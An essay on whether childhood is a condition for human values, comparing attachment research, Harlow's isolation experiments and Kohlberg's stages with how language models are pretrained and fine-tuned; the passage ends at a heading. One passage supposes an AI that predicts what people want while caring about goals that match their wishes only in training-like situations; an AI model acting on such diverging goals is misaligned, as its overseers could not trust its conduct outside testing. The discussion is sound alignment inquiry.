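# Childhood as a Condition for Human Values, and What AI Training Has in Its Place

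## What a childhood supplies and what AI training supplies

Most people grow up to care, to some degree, about what happens to others. They all first spend fifteen or twenty years as children, while adults feed, protect and correct them and gradually give them more independence. Psychologists have argued for most of a century over how childhood shapes a person's values, meaning lasting dispositions to care about some outcomes and to act on that care. The argument now also matters to companies that build AI systems. They want machines whose goals agree with human ones (the field calls this the alignment problem), and they train those machines by a process with no obvious equivalent of childhood.

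In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik describes child-rearing as the alignment problem that humans have always had. Parents have to produce intelligent, autonomous beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. Human children need an exceptional amount of care, and they get it from a wider circle of people than other young primates do. That care lets them experiment safely. Gopnik writes that caregivers "somehow" manage all this, and much of developmental psychology tries to explain how.

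### The human existence proof

Some alignment researchers draw a hopeful argument, called the human existence proof, from the same fact. General intelligences with benign values already exist, since many people are kind, some even to animals, which have no power to repay them. The genome can't specify those values in full, because it contains no information about a particular sister or a particular dog, yet people come to love both. So some learning process, running within one lifetime on fairly crude innate rewards, produces minds that care about others, and a machine might run a process like it. The argument doesn't depend on people being reliably good. Variation even supports it, because something must explain why some people are kind and others callous, and an engineer who understood the cause could aim for kindness.

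The human example shows that one kind of learner can acquire benign values under the conditions in which people acquire them, and those conditions have always included a childhood. If years of dependence or a steady caregiver help produce those values, the short version of this existence proof omits a premise, and the proof offers hope only for machines that get those things or some substitute. If childhood is merely how large-brained mammals happen to reach adulthood, the proof doesn't need that premise.

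Another possible source of human values, besides childhood, is the child's own brain. In the discussion under *Nature less than nurture for AIs*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that being raised in a loving family would have no effect on a rock. Most children learn to play with others because their brains make them want to, and no environment supplies that drive. The web page *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, part of the online supplement to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, makes the related point that a child's reactions to an upbringing come from a human brain. Byrnes is pessimistic about inferring how superintelligence will behave from humans and language models. In his *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a fictional optimist appeals to that evidence, but the narrator still expects superintelligence to be ruthless.

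The other rival explanation for people's decency is the society around them as adults. According to *Alignment is social*, getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others is the basic alignment challenge of human societies. If so, some of the decency that people credit to a good upbringing may come from neighbours, reputation and courts, and would fade without them.

Ordinary families can't settle this, because in ordinary families everything comes together. The evidence has to come from childhoods that lacked something, and for that it helps to take the bundle apart:

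- Long dependence: for years a child can't survive without other people, and so lives at close quarters with their moods and wishes.
- A stable caregiver: most children have one or a few particular adults to whom they turn for comfort and safety, a bond that psychologists call attachment.
- Age-bound windows: some experiences have an effect at one age that they can't have later, and researchers call such a stretch of development a critical period.
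- Staged moral learning: people acquire values at a level that suits their abilities at the time, and, as *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues in a position paper on future AI agents, the early ones (don't throw tantrums, say) go on constraining choices as abilities grow.
- Responsibility granted by degrees: adults let a child cross the road, then mind a sibling, then handle money, and watch how each step goes before they allow the next.

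### Scaffolding

The last two conditions depend on an adult who can judge what a child can almost do alone. Helping the child with those things, and withdrawing the help as the child improves, is usually called scaffolding.

The idea has roots in the work of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a "zone of proximal development", the distance between the problems a child can solve alone and those the child can solve with help from an adult or a more capable peer. *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004) recounts that Vygotsky gave examples of children who did equally well alone but very differently with help, and that he thought the assisted level was the better guide for teaching.

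The term "scaffolding" came from Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*. They studied a tutor helping 30 children, aged three to five, to fit 21 blocks together into a pyramid. The tutor left each child to work out as much as possible, offered verbal help before physical help, and chose the next move based on the child's last success or failure. *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* reproduces Barbara Rogoff's later summary of the tutor's jobs, which are to win the child's interest, reduce the number of steps, keep the child working toward the goal, point out the gap between the attempt and the ideal, control frustration, and demonstrate.

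Help counts as scaffolding only if it is eventually withdrawn. Pea remarks that a parent who kept helping a child who could already manage would look strange, and help that never fades is closer to what a calculator does for someone who never learns long division. Pea also complains that educators have stretched the word to cover almost any aid to learning. Applying it to values stretches it further, because the children in the 1976 study were learning to build a pyramid rather than to be kind.

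Toddlers can show kindness when they are the tutors. Wood (2021), in *Development of Helping and Tutoring Skills in Children*, recalls a colleague's experiment in which one toddler had learned to get cookies out of a transparent tube and had eaten enough of them. A second toddler then tried, failed and grew frustrated. By 18 months to two years, children in the first toddler's position would help without prompting.

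### Knowing a norm, reasoning about it, caring about it

That toddler could not have explained a duty to assist, whereas a competent swindler could explain it, identify the rule each fraud breaks, argue the hard cases, and still feel no guilt. Knowing a norm means being able to tell what other people approve of and condemn. Reasoning about it means working out what it implies in a new case, and on what grounds. Caring about it means that the harm or unfairness moves a person to act, even when acting requires a sacrifice and nobody is looking.

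Much of the confusion in this subject comes from confusing moral knowledge, reasoning and caring, so that one is measured and another is reported. Asking a child whether hitting is wrong shows what the child knows. Asking the child to explain their answer to a dilemma shows how they reason. Only conduct reveals much about caring, and even conduct is ambiguous when a reward or an audience is present.

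*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) grants that language models can imitate human value judgments with remarkable fidelity, but denies that they have values of their own. It says they have "acquired preferences", which are learned from outside and invoked when the context calls for them. Learning from outside can't be the whole objection, since children also take many of their values from other people.

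*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* states the worry without relying on a theory of inherent values. An AI may find it easy to predict what people want, yet care about things that match their wishes only in situations like those of its training. Evolution similarly shaped human motives by their effect on reproduction. The people who invented birth control understood reproduction, but their motives no longer reliably led to it. An AI's skill at imitation is little evidence either way of what it cares about, because, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out, an AI can imitate a drunk without being drunk.

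Even language models' knowledge of norms is incomplete. Psychologists call the habit of copying actions that a task doesn't require and no norm demands "over-imitation". *Reading the Room* (2026) found that language models over-imitate too, but aren't as selective as people about which of the copied acts carry a norm.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Developers set the weights in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced.

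Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The weights start out untrained, and the developers adjust them to make the model better at predicting text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that training pushes upward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here *x* is a passage of *T* tokens, θ is the model's weights, and *P* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. A probability of one half adds −0.69 to the sum, and a probability of one in a hundred adds −4.6, so confident wrong guesses lower the sum a lot. A kind sentence and a cruel one add the same amount if the model gives their tokens the same probabilities.

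AI training uses enormous amounts of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.5 trillion tokens of initial pretraining over about six weeks for the larger of its two models. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) reports 15.1 trillion tokens for the team's biggest model. The team's pretraining data included roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which other software had generated.

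Developers usually shuffle training data at random. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) say they do this because it keeps pipelines simple, allows parallel processing and helps statistical convergence. The paper proposes replacing the practice with something closer to an upbringing. It also argues that values come late in training for historical reasons, not on principle. On its account, early models were so weak that developers focused on making them capable, then added alignment at the end when it became pressing.

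By contrast, a child who is starting to talk hears a few familiar people speak simply, mostly about things in front of them. The child also wants things. In *Nature less than nurture for AIs*, Byrnes gives the example of "I'm hungry", which a child says when hungry but a pure text predictor produces where a person would probably have said it. If engineers wired in a hunger signal, training would teach the model to ignore it as useless for prediction.

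Pretraining still supplies some values. Human text is full of praise, blame and remorse, and Aydin and colleagues say that a model takes up whichever values the text contains. They add that children may become decent people without ever being able to recite the rules they live by.

Midtraining keeps the same objective but changes the text the model learns from. The K2 Team's biggest model trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with longer documents and more reasoning, code and examples of instructions being followed. The learning rate, which governs how far each batch of text can shift the weights, fell to a tenth of its peak. Ettinger and colleagues spent only about a day and a half on this stage, and included instruction data and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for later training.

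Earlier training can determine whether later training works at all. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the OctoThinker study, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama models. Qwen's midtraining had included a lot of reasoning, so those models already had some ability to correct themselves, which the recipe could strengthen.

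The closest equivalent to midtraining in a child's life is school, which also uses selected material and assumes that the pupil arrives ready to learn. A falling learning rate also looks a little like a developmental window closing, except that engineers set the schedule and can raise the rate again. Researchers have begun to use midtraining for values as well as skills. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites work on "alignment midtraining" from earlier that year.

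A model at this point can continue any text fluently, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good responses to example requests. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes this stage as teaching the model to follow requests, call tools, keep up a conversation and arrive at a final answer. Many developers then train on pairs of better and worse responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring program or a judge marks the outcome, and the model is updated to make successful behaviour more likely. Post-training took Ettinger and colleagues about nine days, compared with 47 for everything before it.

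Textbook descriptions place alignment with human values in this last stage of training, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* calls the reinforcement learning stage crucial for it. In practice, developers also use this stage for much else. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five separate specialists, in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following with abstention, and then merged them into one model within minutes. These are skills, although abstention at least borders on conduct.

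The team fitted its training recipes to what each model could manage. When reinforcement learning on mathematics made the smallest model's outputs lose their variety, the engineers alternated mathematics with coding. A tutor helping a child build with blocks can make this kind of adjustment after each move, whereas the engineers made theirs after a training run had failed.

Children are corrected too, but from their first years, while their abilities are still small, and by people they already know and depend on. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find that AI alignment training also involves human judgment at every stage, from choosing the data to rating responses and auditing the finished system. The people involved act more like editors or examiners than like parents.

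The K2 Team tested its models throughout development, and before release made them cheaper to run and checked them for safety. Anyone may then download the weights, and every copy starts with the same abilities and flaws. A sixteen-year-old with a first job has a supervisor, a short list of permitted tasks and a family that will hear if something goes wrong. Voudouris and colleagues observe that AI systems remain outside the social norms and institutions that make it reasonably safe to give work to a person.

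## Separated infants and monkeys raised alone, 1940s to 1970s

In the 1940s most psychologists thought that a baby loved its mother because she fed it. They held that hunger, thirst and pain were the basic drives, and that the mother relieved them until, after enough feeds, her face and voice became pleasant in themselves. Psychoanalysts also gave breastfeeding a central role. On this view, an orphanage that kept its babies fed, warm and clean did most of what a mother does. Zhang (2017) writes in *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* that many researchers even thought too much closeness would hold a child back or leave it over-dependent as an adult.

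The psychoanalyst René Spitz compared infants in an orphanage with infants whose mothers were raising them in prison. According to McGill University's *History Module*, the prison children in their second and third years walked and talked about as well as children in ordinary families. Only two of the 26 orphanage children could walk and say a few words. Food doesn't explain that gap, but their mothers' absence may not explain all of it either, because the orphanage babies also had very little to look at, handle or do.

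### Bowlby's thieves

John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist and psychoanalyst, wanted to know how separation affected a child's character. In 1944 he published a study comparing 44 young thieves seen at a London child guidance clinic with 44 children from the same clinic who hadn't stolen. He judged 14 of the thieves to be "affectionless", meaning they seemed to care about nobody. Twelve of those 14 had spent a long period away from their mothers early in life, often in hospitals or foster homes. Only five of the other 30 thieves and two of the 44 comparison children had.

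Those numbers are striking, and they concern something close to values, since these children stole and apparently didn't mind. But Bowlby made the diagnoses himself, knowing the children's histories, which he had pieced together years after the events, largely from what parents remembered. Separated children who turned out fine had no reason to visit the clinic, so he never counted them. Whatever caused each separation, such as illness, poverty or a parent who didn't want the child, could also have done the harm on its own.

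The World Health Organization then asked Bowlby to report on the mental health of homeless children. In his 1951 report, he collected studies from Europe and the United States and concluded that a young child needs a warm and continuous relationship with a mother or a permanent substitute. He compared this to the body's need for vitamins. Many of the studies he relied on had the same faults as his own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They also grouped children who had lost a mother with children who had never had one.

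Bowlby's next study, which he and his colleagues published in 1956, examined 60 children who had spent months in a tuberculosis sanatorium before the age of four. The children differed from their classmates much less than he had expected, and he conceded in print that he and others had been wrong to say that such children commonly become affectionless.

A weaker version of the idea survives in research on callous-unemotional traits (low guilt, low empathy and little concern for others), which psychologists now measure with questionnaires. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) connects these traits to Bowlby's affectionless youths and cites a meta-analysis in which children with insecure attachments tended to score higher. The paper adds that the traits can also lead to separation, because a callous, aggressive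 child can exhaust foster parents until the placement breaks down and the child loses another caregiver. Bowlby's patients could have included both kinds of high-scoring children the paper describes. Some seem to have inherited a lack of emotional response, while others react strongly but have learned to shut off their feelings after abuse or neglect.

### Attachment theory

If food doesn't explain a child's love, the pain of losing one particular person needs another explanation. Bowlby found one in ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* recounts that he started reading the field's founders in 1951. Goslings follow the first large moving thing they see after hatching, even if it never feeds them. In 1958 Bowlby proposed that human babies also inherit responses (sucking, clinging, following, crying and smiling) that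 keep an adult close. He spent the next two decades building a theory on that idea.

In Bowlby's theory, a frightened, tired or sick baby cries or crawls until an adult is near, and then calms down. Over the first year, the baby comes to seek one person or a few people in particular. When one of them is close and nothing is wrong, the child is free to explore, using that person as a secure base. It goes off, looks back, returns and goes off again. From hundreds of such episodes, the child builds what Bowlby called an internal working model, a set of expectations about whether others will come when needed and whether the child is someone they would come for. He thought people carry these expectations into later relationships.

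A theory of values depends almost entirely on the working model, which is also the hardest part to observe. A child could learn from reliable care to expect comfort from other people without learning to be concerned for them.

Bowlby also described three stages in a child's response when the caregiver disappears. As *Experimental Psychopathology in Nonhuman Primates* (McKinney, Suomi and Harlow, 1975) summarises them, the child first protests, out of anxiety, then despairs, out of grief, and finally becomes detached, as a defence.

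The psychologist Mary Ainsworth, who had worked with Bowlby in London, designed the Strange Situation to measure the attachment his theory described. The procedure takes about 20 minutes and suits babies of roughly 12 to 18 months. A baby and a parent enter an unfamiliar room with toys, and a stranger joins them. The parent leaves and comes back, then leaves again. The baby is briefly alone before the stranger returns, followed by the parent. Observers watch the reunions most closely. A secure baby may cry at the separation but goes to the parent, settles and returns to the toys. An avoidant baby turns away or carries on as though nothing had happened. A resistant baby demands contact but angrily pushes it away and doesn't settle. Later researchers added a disorganised category for babies with no consistent way of seeking comfort.

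The procedure measures the baby's relationship with a particular parent more than the baby's own traits, since the same baby can be secure with one parent and insecure with the other. The result also depends on how unusual a brief separation seems to the baby, which is one reason the proportions in each category vary between countries. Nobody in the procedure needs the baby's help, so a secure rating is not direct evidence of kindness.

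### Wire and cloth

Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, could separate rhesus monkeys from their mothers at random, which Bowlby couldn't do with human babies. His laboratory had already taken more than 60 newborn monkeys from their mothers and raised them on bottles. The staff noticed that the infants clung to the cloth pads on their cage floors and had tantrums when someone took the pads away to clean them.

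*The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) describes an experiment in which eight newborn monkeys each lived with two heated dummies, one of bare wire mesh and one of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth. Four of the infants got milk only from the cloth dummy, and the other four only from the wire one. Both groups spent most of their contact time on the cloth dummy. Over 165 days, the infants that fed from the wire dummy became less interested in it, although the feeding theory predicted that they would grow fonder of it as they fed.

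Harlow then frightened the infants with a moving toy bear, and they ran to the cloth dummy, a block of wood in a towel, whichever dummy had fed them. He also put four of them in an unfamiliar room, six feet in each direction. When the cloth dummy was there, they clutched it, and after a few sessions they began leaving it to handle the other objects and then returning. Without it they froze, rocked, screamed or ran about, and their scores for emotional disturbance were twice as high. The dummy's role looks a lot like that of Bowlby's secure base.

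Harlow also said that the infants' love for the cloth dummy was as strong as love for a real mother. He based this on only two mother-raised infants, and the claim didn't hold up well. Monkeys that grew up with cloth mothers but no playmates generally failed to mate normally as adults, so young monkeys evidently need more than comfort.

In a less famous part of the same study, four control infants had no dummy until they were 250 days old. When the dummies arrived, the infants screamed and stayed as far away as they could, and Harlow thought at first that the critical period for attachment had passed. The panic faded within 12 to 48 hours. Ten days later these infants were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth dummy, roughly half as long as the infants that had lived with one from birth. About two months after the dummies arrived, the cloth dummy's presence halved their disturbance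 scores too, although they still didn't rush to it as the others did.

Bowlby and Harlow were soon citing each other. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* quotes the historian Frank van der Horst and his colleagues, who found that Bowlby used Harlow's monkey research to support his theory, while Harlow tried to fit that research to Bowlby's framework. The agreement between Bowlby and Harlow is therefore weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would have been.

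### Total isolation

For *Total social isolation in monkeys* (1965), Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow kept newborn monkeys for three, six or twelve months in chambers where they could not see or touch another monkey.

Monkeys isolated for three months came out in a state of shock, and at least one stopped eating and died, but the survivors were playing normally within weeks. Six months of isolation did much more damage. These monkeys huddled, rocked and clutched themselves, and they hardly played with normal monkeys of their own age. Those isolated for twelve months didn't play at all. They were so defenceless that the researchers stopped putting them with normal monkeys their age after ten weeks, for fear they would be killed.

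Isolation severely damaged these monkeys' social behaviour, but they could still learn. *Development of Social Behavior in an Adult Total Isolate Rhesus Monkey* (Strongin, Gluck and Frank, 1977) cites earlier work in which isolated monkeys matched ordinary ones on all but complex learning tasks.

Few of the monkeys raised alone would mate, so the Wisconsin researchers made some of the females pregnant by force. Harlow and Suomi (1971), in *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys*, report that most of these "motherless mothers" ignored or abused their first infants, and that several killed them. The surviving infants kept climbing back onto their mothers, and from the fourth month some of the mothers gave in. The infants that succeeded eventually nursed more and were punished less than the infants of normal mothers. The mothers that gave in were adequate or good mothers to their later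 babies, while most of those that resisted for the whole six months stayed brutal or negligent. The infants may have changed their mothers, as Harlow and Suomi believed, or the mothers that gave in may have been less damaged to begin with.

The laboratory also raised infants together from birth without mothers, and they clung to each other. McKinney and colleagues describe four such infants that the researchers separated 20 times, for four days at a time, starting at three months of age. The infants protested and then despaired every time. So a monkey can become attached to a companion that has never fed or protected it.

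Peers are still a poor replacement for a mother. In the studies that Zhang reviews, peer-raised monkeys played less as infants than mother-raised ones, were more fearful and ended up ranking lower in their group. But they escaped the worst effects of isolation. Zhang also cites recent research suggesting that, with modern methods, peer-rearing need not disturb aggression, rank, mating or emotional behaviour.

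### The younger therapists

For several years the Wisconsin group believed that six months of total isolation ruined a monkey permanently. They and others had tried showing isolated monkeys slides of other monkeys, giving them electric shocks for failing to approach others, and introducing them gradually to the test room, but none of these methods worked well. When isolated monkeys were put with normal monkeys of the same age, they eventually played a little, but clumsily and only with each other, and the normal monkeys often attacked them.

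Harlow and Suomi thought that each earlier attempt had supplied only part of what a monkey raised alone needed. Age-mates offered a complex social life but no safe contact, while cloth dummies offered only safe contact. The right companion would cling without attacking and would itself be learning to play, which roughly describes a normal rhesus infant at three or four months.

So they paired four males that had spent their first six months in isolation with four females three months younger. Each isolate met its "therapist" for two hours a day, three days a week, for a month, then joined group sessions in a playroom. At first the isolates huddled in a corner, and the younger monkeys went over and clung to them. Within a week in the cages the isolates were clinging back, and within two weeks they were joining in play. By age one they were almost indistinguishable from their therapists in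 how much they explored, moved about and played.

Young male rhesus monkeys wrestle, while females mostly chase. The males raised in isolation had only female therapist monkeys to play with, but they ended up wrestling anyway, so they hadn't simply copied what they saw. Evidently, some of their normal development could still happen once they had a partner. The therapists' help also became more demanding at about the pace the isolates could manage, as good scaffolding does, but this happened because the therapists were growing up, without a tutor planning it.

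Suomi and Harlow published a fuller account in 1972, and *Monkey Psychiatrists* likewise reports near-normal behaviour within six months. In 1975 Melinda Novak and Harlow described similar recoveries after a full year of isolation. McKinney and colleagues concluded that the idea of a rigid critical period for social behaviour was false. The University of Oregon's *Harry F. Harlow, Monkey Love Experiments* still repeats the refuted claim that isolated infants were permanently damaged.

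The treatment was tried on only four animals, and they were compared with records of earlier isolates rather than with an untreated group. Age also seems to matter. Strongin and colleagues tried the treatment on an eleven-year-old female that had spent her first nine months in isolation, housing her with an infant for 20 weeks. Social behaviour rose from under 1 percent of her recorded behaviour to about 17 percent. She groomed the infant and slept beside it, but kept slapping and biting herself as before. When the researchers moved her into a group of other adult isolates, her social behaviour fell to zero for the first two weeks, though this was a hard test because her new companions were aggressive and as badly raised as she was. Some adults do improve. Missakian (1972), in *Effects of adult social experience on patterns of reproductive activity*, found that two of three severely disturbed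 adult males hurt themselves less and paced less after joining a group.

### From monkeys to values

A monkey raised in a closed chamber loses its mother, but also touch, play, other monkeys' faces and calls, and practice at nearly everything, so the experiments can't prove that a creature without early love grows up without a conscience. McKinney and colleagues list several explanations for the damage. Senses might waste away from disuse, some part of the nervous system might fail to mature, the animal might miss lessons that later learning builds on, or leaving the chamber might be a shock. Letting isolates get used to the test room beforehand made little difference, which counts against shock, but nobody had the data to choose among the other explanations. The experiments with cloth dummies and peer groups partly separate comfort from play, and the animals seem to need both.

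Another problem is that none of the recorded outcomes is clearly a moral failure. Researchers recorded fear, rocking, self-biting, misdirected attacks and failed mating. The closest to a moral failure is that adult isolates would attack infants, which normal monkeys rarely do. These attacks may not have been cruelty, because the same isolates would also attack a dominant adult male, which is close to suicidal. They may have been unable to tell whom it was safe or normal to attack. An animal that finds every touch alarming might also strike out at an infant without malice. Similarly, the therapist monkeys restored play and contact, but nobody tested whether they had restored anything like concern.

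McKinney and colleagues were cautious about comparing the isolated monkeys with humans. Other professionals had called the monkeys autistic, schizophrenic, psychotic or depressed, but McKinney and colleagues thought none of these labels was justified. They couldn't name a human childhood that resembled total isolation, apart from a few cases of drastic neglect.

Closely related monkeys can react differently to losing a mother. Charles Kaufman and Leonard Rosenblum, whose work McKinney and colleagues describe, removed mothers from social groups of two macaque species for four weeks and left the infants behind. Three of four pigtail infants searched frantically, then sat hunched and inactive for days. The bonnet infants didn't become depressed in this way. Bonnet mothers spend much of their time in contact with other females, so their infants already knew other adults and clung to them when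 the mother was gone. Pigtail infants spend almost all their early time with their mothers, and they had no other adult to turn to. If a bonnet infant can cope with the help of another familiar adult, it's hard to see how the rhesus results could establish that a human child needs one irreplaceable person.

Strongin and colleagues note that rhesus and pigtail macaques differ in how they behave after total isolation. But they add that isolated chimpanzees, which are more closely related to humans, behave much like isolated rhesus monkeys.

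The separations most like ordinary human ones were much shorter. Robert Hinde's group took rhesus mothers away for six days when their infants were about seven months old, then returned them. Five months later, the infants were still less willing than others to approach strange objects in a strange cage. After two years the difference had shrunk, but the separated monkeys were still less active. Some infants took the separation worse than others, which Hinde traced to their earlier relationship with their mother.

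### Objections, and what came later

Harlow's laboratory built a steel trough with sloping sides, known as the "pit of despair", and kept young monkeys in it alone for weeks to make them depressed. It also restrained females so that males could mate with them. PETA's *Sanitizing Sadism* condemns the cruelty and adds that the isolation experiments taught nothing, because everyone already knew that isolation devastates social animals. The second charge is only partly fair. In 1958 many experts did not believe that contact mattered more than milk, and in 1970 the people who knew most about isolated monkeys did not expect them to recover. One can still think that these discoveries did not justify the harm to the monkeys, and researchers learned much less from the trough than from the cloth dummies.

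One of the doubters was John Gluck, who had been Harlow's student in the late 1960s and helped run the study of the eleven-year-old isolate. Popular Science describes how his concern for the animals grew over his three decades as a leading researcher. Scientific American's *Cruel Experiments on Infant Monkeys Still Happen All the Time* argues that experiments that take infant monkeys from their mothers cause profound and unnecessary suffering and should stop.

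Researchers have mostly given up total isolation, partly for ethical reasons, and Zhang thinks ethical rules would now most likely forbid Harlow's extreme methods. Later studies separate infant monkeys briefly, raise them with peers, or leave them with mothers who have to do unpredictable amounts of work for food. These milder methods also suit this purpose better scientifically, because they deprive infants of fewer things at once and are closer to what happens to children.

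The most useful later study used random assignment, which Bowlby's study of thieves lacked. In *Primate Evidence on the Late Health Effects of Early Life Adversity*, Conti, Hansman and colleagues (2012) analysed the records of 231 rhesus monkeys that had been randomly assigned at birth to be raised by a mother, with peers, or with a dummy mother and some time with peers. The motherless groups had worse health in the long run, and a normal social life later did not make up for it. So a monkey that plays normally at one year old, as Harlow and Suomi's isolates did, may still have been harmed in ways that its play does not show.

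Work on the brain is less settled. *Abnormality of anxious behaviors and functional connectivity* compared 14 peer-raised monkeys with 11 mother-raised ones and found that the peer-raised monkeys had abnormal anxiety and abnormal links between the frontal lobe and the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Zhang reports that the few monkey studies of the amygdala's size found no change, while studies of maltreated children have found it larger, smaller or the same. Not all early hardship is harmful. Zhang cites experiments in which mild stress early in life made monkeys better at holding back impulses, which is part of behaving well.

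## Theories of how moral judgment and conscience develop, 1932 to the 2000s

Harlow recorded monkeys' behavior, including whether they attacked infants. Unlike monkeys, children can answer questions about whether an act is wrong from about the age of three, and for much of the twentieth century psychologists studied moral development mainly through those answers.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget began his research for *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932) by asking boys to teach him to play marbles. He then asked them where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them. Crain writes in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (1985) that younger children thought adults or God had handed down the rules and nobody could change them. From about 10 or 11, children saw rules as devices for getting along, which the players could change if everyone agreed.

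Piaget found a similar change in how children assign blame. He told them about one boy who broke 15 cups while trying to help his mother, and another who broke a single cup while trying to steal cookies. Younger children usually thought the first boy had done worse because he broke more cups, while older children judged the boys by what they were trying to do. Piaget probably set the age of this change too late, because his story paired the good motive with much greater damage. When Sharon Nelson used pictures to make the motives obvious in 1980, even three-year-olds took them into account.

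Piaget credited the change largely to other children. A child can't argue with a parent on equal terms, but in a game of marbles no player has the authority to settle a dispute, so the players have to bargain. If he was right, even loving parents can't teach fairness by themselves.

### Heinz and the druggist

For his 1958 dissertation at the University of Chicago, Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's work into adolescence by interviewing 72 Chicago boys, aged 10, 13 and 16, about a series of dilemmas. In the best known, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has a drug that might save her. The druggist paid $200 for the radium in it and wants $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only half of that, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest. Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

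Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their verdicts. He sorted the reasons into six stages, and a person can defend or condemn the theft at any stage. Some of the reasons below paraphrase answers that Crain reports, and the others illustrate Kohlberg's definitions.

| Stage | Heinz was right, because | Heinz was wrong, because |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | He asked first and didn't take anything big, so nobody will punish him | Stealing is against the law, and he'll go to jail |
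| 2. Self-interest and exchange | He may need his wife to look after the children, and she might return the favour | Prison could cost him more years than she is worth to him |
| 3. Being a good person | A loving husband doesn't sit back and watch his wife die | Decent people don't steal, and his family would be ashamed of him |
| 4. Keeping society in order | He took on a duty to his wife when he married, though he must accept the penalty | If everyone with a good motive broke the law, there would be chaos |
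| 5. Social contract and rights | The right to life comes before property, and a law that ignores this needs changing | Citizens agreed on the law and should change it by democratic means |
| 6. Universal principles | Anyone who might turn out to be the wife, the druggist or Heinz would put life first | Other patients may need the same dose, and their lives count equally |

Kohlberg called stages 1 and 2 preconventional, because the child sees morality as something powerful people impose. At stages 3 and 4, the conventional level, people speak as members of a family or a society. At stages 5 and 6, the postconventional level, they ask what any society ought to value. A small child and a judge might both answer that theft is against the law. When the interviewer asks why that matters, the child can only say that Heinz would be punished, while the judge can explain what laws are for.

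Kohlberg believed that neither genes nor teaching produced this sequence. In *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education* (1971), he describes his son, who at four refused to eat meat because killing animals was bad. The boy kept refusing for six months despite his parents' arguments. After hearing a story about Arctic seal hunters, he said it would be all right to eat the hunters. Kohlberg took this as evidence that children build their own values as they think about their experience. But the boy could easily have picked up his premise, that killing is bad, from his parents.

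Kohlberg thought people move up a stage when an argument exposes a problem that their current thinking can't handle. His student Moshe Blatt tried to bring this about in 12 weekly discussions with sixth graders. Blatt encouraged arguments one stage above those of most of the class, which resembles scaffolding. More than half the students moved up a full stage. Crain reports that students in later attempts usually moved up a third of a stage or less, though still more than students in classes without the discussions.

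### Evidence for the stages

If the stages are real steps in development, each person should pass through them in order. Interviewing children of different ages can't show this, because it doesn't reveal how the 16-year-olds reasoned at 10. When Kohlberg and others followed teenagers over time, some seemed to skip a stage or slip back, so Kohlberg rewrote the scoring system.

In 1983 Anne Colby, Kohlberg and their colleagues published 20 years of data on the boys from his original study, whom they had interviewed every three or four years. They used seven of the boys to develop the new scoring manual and tested it on 51 others. None of the 51 skipped a stage, and only about 6 percent showed signs of going backwards. On average, the boys reasoned at their main stage about two-thirds of the time. Four other longitudinal studies gave similar results, although in two of them up to 15 percent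 of people went backwards.

Keeping the seven boys separate was a sensible precaution, but the revision changed the theory substantially. In 1971 Kohlberg had described a man named Richard who reached stage 6 at age 24, and had reported that stage 5 reasoning was already prominent in middle-class American boys of 16. Under the new rules, stage 4 didn't become dominant until the men were in their twenties or thirties, and stage 5 appeared only in the mid-twenties and stayed rare. The researchers dropped stage 6 from the manual because they couldn't find people who consistently reasoned that way. So the evidence for an orderly sequence is good up to stage 4. The higher stages are mostly moral philosophy, and Kohlberg took much of it from John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know what position in society they would occupy.

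Kohlberg also claimed that the sequence was the same everywhere. In Taiwan he asked boys about a man whose wife was starving. Many said the man should steal food for her because a funeral would cost a lot. In a nearby Atayal village, where funerals were less elaborate, boys said he should steal it because he needed her to cook. Kohlberg scored both answers at stage 2 because both groups valued the wife for her usefulness.

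John Snarey's 1985 review covered 45 studies in 27 countries and broadly supported the order of the lower stages. He found stage 5 reasoning in many cities outside the West, but none in traditional village societies. Kohlberg argued that care and empathy work well enough where everyone knows everyone, so villagers have no reason to think about legal systems. Critics blamed the theory itself. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg’s Theory* summarizes their objection that ranking individual principles above tradition conflicts with the values of collectivist cultures. Both explanations may be partly true, and under either one, a villager's low score is weak evidence that the villager is less moral than someone who scores higher.

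### The Defining Issues Test

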